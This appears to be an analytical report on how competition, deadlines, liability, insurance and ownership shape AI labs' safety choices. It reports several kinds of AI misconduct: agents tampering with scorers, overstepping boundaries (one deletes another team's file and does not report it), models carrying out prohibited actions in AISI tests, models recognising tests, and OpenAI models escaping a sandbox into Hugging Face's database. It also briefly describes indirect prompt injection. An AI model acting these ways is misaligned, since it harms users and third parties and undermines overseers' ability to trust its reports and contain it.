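The archive's data supported the prediction. Structures that looked more promising in advance attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that improving these low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971.

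Hill and Stein's evidence suggests that the race itself lowers quality. They looked separately at scientists whose jobs give them less reason to care about publishing first, and found that the quality of their work fell less on promising proteins than other scientists' did. If the only problem were that important proteins are harder to work out, both groups' work should have suffered equally. Difficulty may still explain some of the remaining difference.

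Scientists gain less from being first than their haste might suggest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish. These teams still got some of the credit, though the winners received more attention. Models of an AI race mostly rely on a very large prize, but if scientists rush for a modest advantage, labs might too, even in a market where the lead changes every few months.

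Based on Hill and Stein's result, we would also expect labs to rush their most commercially promising models the most. However, a lab can spend more on a promising model as well as finish it faster, and it can fix a model after launch.

### Deadlines without a rival

The US Food and Drug Administration has no competitors, but since 1992 the law has set target dates for its decisions on new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs the agency approved shortly before these dates were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times.

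One possible explanation is that reviewers rush to meet the deadline. Another is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them are still undecided as the deadline approaches. These drugs might have had more problems whenever they were approved.

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li studied deadlines that no law sets, such as the end of a month or year, and found the pattern in regulators' decisions around the world. The end of December has no obvious connection with how difficult a drug is to assess, so it is a somewhat better test of haste, although officials may still choose which cases to hurry through. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over time, or reviewing some drugs from busy periods again before final approval.

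These studies measure the effect of deadlines rather than competition. A lab could create the same problem by promising investors a launch by the end of the quarter, even if no competitor were close. In that case, reducing competition would help less than making the deadline easier to move.

### Garages that compete to be lenient

Car owners in New York State must have their vehicles' emissions tested, usually at a private garage. Most owners want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage the owners choose. A garage that fails a polluting car risks losing the owner's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

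In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other test sites in the state. Sites with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased passes further, but by less than the one before. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

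To check whether cars were simply cleaner in places with many garages, Bennett and colleagues used a change in the testing rules. From 2004, New York tested cars from model year 1996 onwards by reading their onboard computers. Older cars still had a tailpipe test, which a dishonest mechanic could fake by testing a cleaner car instead. Competition raised pass rates more for these older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate. Differences in how well people maintain their cars are unlikely to produce a gap at exactly that model year.

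New garages, which had few customers and a high risk of failure, were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition. Garages whose customers were less likely to leave responded less to competition. Both findings fit the idea that fear of losing business drives the cheating.

Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. These figures include all cheating, however, and some would presumably remain even if every town had only one garage.

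Carmakers also tended to cheat more on emissions where competition was fiercer, according to a study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. The researchers modelled emissions, competition, prices and the strictness of standards, measuring competition by each company's market share and the number of similar cars a buyer could choose. They could not rely on laboratory tests, because Volkswagen had fitted devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. AI testers face a related problem with models that can recognise a test, though a model may learn to do so without anyone intending it.

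In AI, the closest equivalent to the garages is the companies that evaluate models. If labs can choose their own testers, and testers need the labs' goodwill to see unreleased models, then more competition between testers could produce more favorable results. Bennett and colleagues mention that credit ratings similarly rose after a third rating agency entered the market. Those agencies are paid by the companies they rate. Unlike most car owners, though, an AI lab has a reason to want a strict test, because it may have to deal with the failures itself.

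### When competition raises quality

Competition also makes many products better. Bennett and colleagues cite Olivares and Cachon (2009), who found that car dealers with more competitors kept more cars in stock, and Matsa (2011), who found a similar effect on supermarkets' stocks. A shopper who finds an empty shelf can go to another shop, so a shop with many rivals has more reason to keep its shelves full. Bennett and colleagues also cite research linking competition to punctual delivery and better health outcomes. But other studies found that factories and some retailers held less stock when they had more competitors.

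Businesses in all these markets try to give customers what they want, such as full supermarket shelves or a pass certificate for their car. Competition therefore improves safety most reliably when customers want safety, can recognise it and can easily go elsewhere. The trouble in New York arose because customers wanted something that harmed other people.

Customers notice when an AI agent exceeds its authority, but not when a model lacks a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and some customers reward models that flatter them. We should therefore expect competition to improve some kinds of AI safety and weaken others.

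### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company launched in December 2026, publicly scores AI agents on a behaviour that customers care about: how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The score covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

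| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These models compete in the same market, yet the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Models from the same company also differ widely. Google launched Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. The overall level of competition can't explain that gap, because it was practically the same for both.

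Launch speed may explain part of the difference between the companies. Google launched four versions of Gemini 4 in seven weeks, while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of unauthorised behaviour, and then came first with GPT-6.2 Astra. But the companies also differ in how they train their models, how large the models are and which tasks they train them for. Anthropic's improvement from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5 could reflect more time, better methods or both. To separate these causes, we would need to know how long each company tested each model and what it changed as a result.

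The scores are uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its apparent tie with Fable 5.2 could hide a real difference. Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Another of Gray Swan's tests produces a different ranking. It measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. These attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company can therefore do well on one kind of safety and badly on another, so it is hard to judge how careful a company is from any single score.

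Models from across the industry also cheat. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in cybersecurity evaluations that prohibited certain actions. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Competitive pressure is one possible reason why every lab has this problem. Another is that they all use reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for a high score however it gets one.

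### Measuring the effect of a rushed launch

The best evidence about AI launches comes from individual cases, such as Google changing its standards after ChatGPT came out and the reported fall in OpenAI's testing time from months to days. These cases can show that a company hurried, but not how much more harm its models caused, because nobody knows what would have happened if it had launched later.

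A statistical study would need records of many launches, including how long testers had, what the system card covered and what went wrong afterwards. It would also need an event that hurried some launches but had no other connection with the model's safety. If a rival's surprise launch met that condition, researchers could compare models that were almost ready when it happened with models from the same company that were further from release.

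Frontier labs may launch too few models for a comparison of hurried and unhurried launches to work well. Suppose serious incidents follow 10% of unhurried launches and 20% of hurried ones. In a sample of 20 launches of each kind, we would expect two incidents after the unhurried launches and four after the hurried ones. Haste doubles the risk in this example, but chance alone could easily produce a gap that small.

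Incident counts can also mislead. A popular model will have more reported failures than an obscure one because more people use it. A company that investigates its mistakes openly, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update, can look worse than one that says nothing. A longer system card may reflect more thorough testing or a more dangerous model.

### Where the evidence agrees

The studies of science and vehicle testing are the strongest evidence that competition can lower quality. In both, the researchers compared groups of people or cars whose results should have differed if competition was the cause, and the results did differ. The experiment is weaker evidence that people respond to a rival's risky choices. None of this work measures how many weeks of testing a lab will give up because of a rival, or how much danger that adds.

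The evidence suggests that competition is most likely to weaken the safeguards that protect outsiders. But cheating by AI agents harms paying customers, who can now compare models before they buy. If businesses use scores like Gray Swan's to choose suppliers, those with the worst results will have a commercial reason to improve.

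## Who pays when a launch causes harm

In the worked example, the company bore 10% of the harm its model caused, but that figure was invented. The real share depends partly on how many victims can collect compensation. To collect, a victim has to connect the harm to a particular model, sue and win, and the company has to be able to pay. If half of the victims can identify the model, a fifth of those sue, and half of those who sue recover their full loss, the company pays 5% of the total.

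### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that the chatbot encouraged their son to depend on it, discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content but never ended a conversation.

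Part of the Raines' case concerns the launch date of GPT-4o, the model their son used. They allege that Altman learned Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May 2024 and moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May. They say this squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. They base these claims on press reports and on remarks by OpenAI staff, one of whom said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

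Another month of testing could have missed GPT-4o's failures in longer conversations if OpenAI had kept asking single questions. According to the Raines, OpenAI had tested the model mainly that way, and it scored 100% on refusing to give self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested the same model in longer conversations, it scored 73.5%.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

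No court has decided between these accounts. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped Raine with about a dozen similar cases so that one court could handle their shared questions, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports. The judge paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The group was still growing in October, when the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

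States have sued too. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. These states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). That may be easier to prove than a wrongful death claim, because a state doesn't have to show that a chatbot caused a particular person's death.

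In November, Oregon sued OpenAI for $2 billion, about 18 days of the company's revenue. The state's attorney general alleges that weak age checks and parental controls contributed to a school shooting in British Columbia, as EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

### Character.AI's settlement and bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including fictional ones. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide.

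In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The filings contain no admission of liability, and the companies did not disclose the terms (Fortune, 2026). Because the amount is secret, other AI companies can't use it to estimate what a similar case would cost them.

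Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The operational problems alone were probably enough to bankrupt it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's report on the court papers, reports that the company's computing bill was $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The lawsuits made things worse, but the bankruptcy is weak evidence that liability can bring down a healthy AI company.

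Character.AI's bankruptcy is evidence of what happens to victims' claims when a company fails. The company had more than $50 million in debt when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won an auction for the chatbot business with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. The cash from both deals totals $44.7 million, which is less than the debt even before lawyers' fees.

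Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, as it explains in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would get the app without most of the old lawsuits, and people with claims against the company would have to seek a share of the sale proceeds. In an American bankruptcy, injured people usually rank behind lenders who hold collateral and behind the costs of the bankruptcy case.

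Forty states and the District of Columbia objected to the rules for the sale. According to Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, the judge said at a hearing that he would overrule the objections. He approved the rules on 4 November. The sales themselves still need his approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of that money went to Character.AI's shareholders. Google was also a defendant in the lawsuits that families settled, so those families had a rich company to collect from. Someone who sues now over a newer harm may be able to collect only from Character.AI, which is bankrupt.

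### People who never used the product

Some of the lawsuits over ChatGPT concern victims who weren't its users. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself after long use of the chatbot. The executor of her estate claims that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. His own estate has also sued, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause his estate's case, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The ruling addressed whether two courts could handle overlapping cases and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

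That month a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. A California judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). An order like this can prevent harm, unlike a payment years later, but the victim must know which product is involved and be able to get to court quickly.

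Many of the people in sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, had less chance of protecting themselves. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 16 January, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of such images and called its practices illegal (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The letter gives a prosecutor's view, not a court's finding.

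The women and children in the pictures gained nothing from the feature. To sue, each of them would have to find the image, identify who requested it and accept that a lawsuit would draw more attention to it. Most will probably never sue. X announced that week that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. If X could add the block within days of the scandal, adding it before the launch would presumably have cost little.

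### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated for a test got into Hugging Face's production database, which its live service depends on, according to City & State PA (2026). A group of states said in a complaint that the intrusion lasted for days and was the most serious of several into outside networks, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Hugging Face had to deal with a breach it had no part in causing, and its users had to worry about their data.

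OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and bore some large costs itself, including weeks of paused research and extra monitoring. These measures reduce the risk of another break-in but don't compensate anyone for the first.

Fifteen states demanded an explanation, and on 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the rights of the public as a whole. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging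 Face hack*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has found. Reports about two other labs partly support this. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) says Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing contractor's mistake. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios) reports that Anthropic had found similar escapes in its own tests.

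The case is less than three weeks old, and these are still allegations. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. If he wins, OpenAI will have more reason to be careful, but the remedies Boone describes don't include payment to Hugging Face. To be compensated, Hugging Face would have to reach a settlement or bring its own claim.

### What the contracts leave with customers

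People have to accept a company's terms before using its chatbot. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A free user could claim at most $100, and someone who had paid $20 a month for the full year could claim at most $240. The terms also sent most disputes with American users to private arbitration instead of court.

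Contractual caps on liability work best against small financial losses. If ChatGPT gives a subscriber bad tax advice that costs $5,000, the cap may well end the matter. A cap is much less reliable when somebody dies, because courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms and a child can often cancel a contract. California law also bars companies from using a contract to escape liability for their own fraud or deliberate injury. A cap can't bind people who never agreed to it, such as Soelberg's mother or Hugging Face.

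Business customers usually take on more risk than they may realise. In their 2025 versions, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms limited most claims to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a travel company pays a lab $200,000 a year for a model that handles bookings, and a fault in a new version makes thousands of wrong bookings that cost $3 million to correct. Even if the company proves that the lab broke the contract, it can recover only $200,000 under such a limit, about 7% of the loss.

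The travel company can't pass the problem on to its own customers so easily. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after a chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$800, but the principle matters to any business that lets the public use a model.

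An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. OpenAI's 2025 business terms required customers to indemnify it against claims arising from the applications they built. In return, both labs promised to defend business customers sued because a model had infringed someone's copyright, unless, for example, the customer had knowingly misused the model. They made no similar promise for cases where a model gave dangerous advice or deleted a client's files.

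Copyright probably gets special treatment because large customers were worried about it and might not have bought the product otherwise. This suggests that customers can make a lab take back some of the risk when they care enough and have bargaining power, which people who are not customers don't have.

### How courts apply existing law

Most claims for injuries caused by AI products rely on two parts of ordinary American law. Under strict product liability, a company pays if a defect in its product caused the injury, no matter how careful the company was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

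California has two tests for a defective design, and the Raines claim that GPT-4o fails both. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Showing that the company could have used a safer design helps a plaintiff with the second test. The Raines point out that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted books and ends the exchange, so OpenAI already had a way to cut off a dangerous conversation.

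Product liability traditionally covers physical things such as cars and ladders, and AI companies have argued that it shouldn't apply to a chatbot's words. In Garcia's case, the federal judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that Character.AI's app was a product for claims about its design, rather than claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Other courts may follow her reasoning but don't have to, and the case settled before a jury or an appeal court could test it. In the European Union, new rules that count software as a product are due to apply from 9 December 2026.

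Testing before a launch is central to a negligence case but matters much less under strict liability. There the main question is how dangerous the product was, so a lab that tested it for a year is in much the same position as one that tested it for a week. The Raines' account of the seven-day review would therefore help them most with their negligence claims, if they can prove it. They would also have to show that more care would have made a difference, and OpenAI's argument about their son's earlier suicidal thoughts bears on that question.

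OpenAI's reply that every lab has trouble controlling its models may be a weak defence to a negligence claim. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for the loss of their barges in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A court might take a similar view of the detection tools that OpenAI had but didn't use in the test that led to the break-in.

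California has chosen to rely on public nuisance law instead, and its chances of success are hard to predict. Paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after California courts held them responsible for a public nuisance caused by lead paint in homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that the state had extended public nuisance law too far.

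### Insurers are backing away

A company can normally insure itself against lawsuits, and an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to check how careful its customer is. But many insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI. A business may learn only after an accident that its existing policy doesn't cover its chatbot.

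Insurers have good reason to be nervous about covering AI, because they have few past accidents to base prices on and one faulty model can harm thousands of their customers at once.

Losses that hit many businesses at once are a serious problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely have many more than 130, so $130 million is enough for nearly every year. If all the businesses use the same model and lose the money together or not at all, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion.

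The labs can buy only limited insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure lower. The full $300 million would pay 15% of what Oregon is asking for. Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures, and their role could grow as claims give them better data.

### When the harm is larger than the company

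A company can't pay more than it owns, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed how this affects safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would order. It treats any harm larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets, so it spends too little on preventing the largest harms.

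Under strict liability, the company chooses the amount of care x that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × min(h, A)

Here x is the money spent on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, h is the harm, and A is what the company owns. The formula for society as a whole would use h in place of the smaller of h and A.

Suppose a company has $500 million, and an $8 million safeguard would lower the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%.

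| Harm from an accident ($ million) | Expected harm avoided ($ million) | Company's expected saving ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 2 |
| 500 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5 |

For the two smaller harms, the safeguard isn't worth its $8 million cost to anyone. For the two larger ones it is worth buying, but the company doesn't buy it because it would save only $5 million of the company's money. The company makes the same choice whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $10 billion. It would need to own at least $800 million for the safeguard to save the company as much as it costs.

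A negligence rule works better here, as Shavell also found. Suppose the courts consider this safeguard part of reasonable care when the harm would be $1 billion or more. A company that buys it owes nothing even if an accident happens, while one that doesn't has a 2% chance of losing $500 million, an expected loss of $10 million. So the company buys the safeguard, and would do so with any assets above $400 million. But a court has to know which safeguard was reasonable, and in a field this new it may have to rely on experts who disagree.

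Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the company has no reason to buy full cover unless a law or a customer requires it. Even with the safeguard, the insurer would have a 1% chance each year of paying for a $10 billion accident, so the cover would cost at least $100 million a year. Without insurance or the safeguard, the company's own expected loss is only $10 million.

Shavell's model leaves out one small reason for more care. If a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to its victims, so the company doesn't bear the whole cost of that spending. The economist Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that this can sometimes even lead to too much care. In this example, it lowers the safeguard's effective cost only from $8 million to about $7.9 million, which is too little to change the result.

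Whether a lab could pay for the harm it causes depends on the lab's size and on the harm. Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion, could pay a $1 billion judgment, but Character.AI could not. No lab could pay for a pandemic or a long failure of a country's power grid, which might cost trillions of dollars. Much of a lab's wealth also depends on investors' confidence, which a disaster would destroy, so the money could disappear when victims needed it. Liability therefore gives large labs a fairly good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but a much weaker one to prevent the catastrophes that many of their safety frameworks address.

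### Reputation and lost customers

A company can also lose money without losing a lawsuit. In February 2023 Google published an advertisement in which Bard made a mistake about a space telescope. Two days later, after the press had reported the mistake, shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 7%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. The mistake had injured nobody, and investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. The fall may therefore have encouraged Google to hurry as much as to be careful.

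Research on other industries suggests that the size of the penalty depends on who is harmed. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied companies that had misreported their finances and estimated that reputational damage cost them over seven times as much as all the legal penalties, because investors and business partners no longer trusted them. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied companies that had broken environmental laws, where the victims were mostly outsiders. Those companies lost only about as much value as the legal penalties, with little sign of a further loss from reputational damage.

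AI labs may well follow the same pattern. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, the same quarter its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also launched a popular new model that quarter, so some customers may have left without visibly reducing the total. Still, a business has little reason to reject the best model because of what happened to another company's database, though it would care a great deal if the database were its own.

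Lawsuits have probably led companies to add some safeguards. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Regulators and the press were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the changes. Both changes came years after the products launched.

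This delay weakens liability in practice. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and two and a half years later no jury has decided whether the company tested it properly. A manager choosing a launch date today can expect the extra sales within weeks, but any verdict only after the company has released several more models. By then the manager may have moved to another company, and early investors may have sold their shares.

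## Who receives the gains

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 left its seven founders with shares worth about $20 billion each and revealed who else profits when a frontier lab succeeds. AI also benefits people who own no shares. Many people use chatbots without paying, and in the United States users seem to have gained far more from AI than the labs earned from it.

### Who owns Anthropic and OpenAI

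Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a listing price of $83. The company initially raised a record $81.3 billion, and the total reached about $93.5 billion after the banks handling the sale bought more shares. At the next day's price of about $85, Anthropic was worth around $1.1 trillion, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

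Anthropic's founders own about 13% of the company, worth $142 billion. Amazon and Google own about 28%, worth $316 billion. Part of Amazon's stake comes from loans it made to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, which it could convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026). The two companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell rival AI (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, 2026), so they would still earn money if another lab took the lead. The listing also made thousands of employees rich.

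Amazon and Google generally can't vote their Anthropic shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each would be about $200 million richer if a successful launch raised the share price by 1%. They have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, which would leave each of them about $40 million of that gain, but the pledge isn't legally binding.

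OpenAI's shares do not yet trade publicly. When it restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The company was then worth about $500 billion, and the foundation's stake $130 billion. OpenAI still loses money, so the value of these stakes depends on profits that investors expect later. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no OpenAI shares, and he received none in the restructuring, so if he has hurried launches, a direct financial stake in the company is unlikely to be the main reason.

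### What Anthropic told its shareholders

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first publish a prospectus, which describes its business and the risks of investing in it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its prospectus to describe threats to its business. The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

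Anthropic also tells investors that its safety measures may reduce sales. Before each release, a team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, considers these substantive safeguards but asks whether the company would keep them after missing a revenue target. Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay, including computing bills, promises to customers and staff pay, before approving a launch, since a company that can't afford a delay will find it hard to order one.

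Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and doesn't intend to slow down unless the whole industry does. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and its shares rose. The delay is evidence against the second conclusion, at least for a short delay.

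A prospectus protects investors, so it concentrates on what they could lose. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI companies should publish a second document about the risks to everyone else. Investors who dislike the risks can refuse to buy the shares, but people who might suffer from a launch can't opt out in the same way.

### What users gain

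Consumer surplus is hard to measure because no money changes hands. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, estimated it by asking Americans to choose between keeping access to generative AI for a month and giving it up for a payment. The average user wanted $98 to give it up, or roughly $97 billion for 2024 across about 82 million adult users. The leading companies' American revenue from generative AI that year was only about $7 billion. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the annual benefit to American consumers at $172 billion by early 2026.

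These estimates may overstate the social benefit. A student who would refuse to give up ChatGPT alone might be happy for the whole class to give it up. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a study of social media. Students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. Users can also misjudge what is good for them, as OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update suggests.

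AI also makes some people more productive at work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour. The least experienced agents improved by about 30%. But workers who produce more don't necessarily earn more. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers and linked their answers to official pay records. AI users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and only 3% to 7% of that gain reached them as higher pay. Employers and customers presumably received some of the rest, and workers may have used some of it to work less hard. The Danish data end in 2024, so they cover much weaker models than today's.

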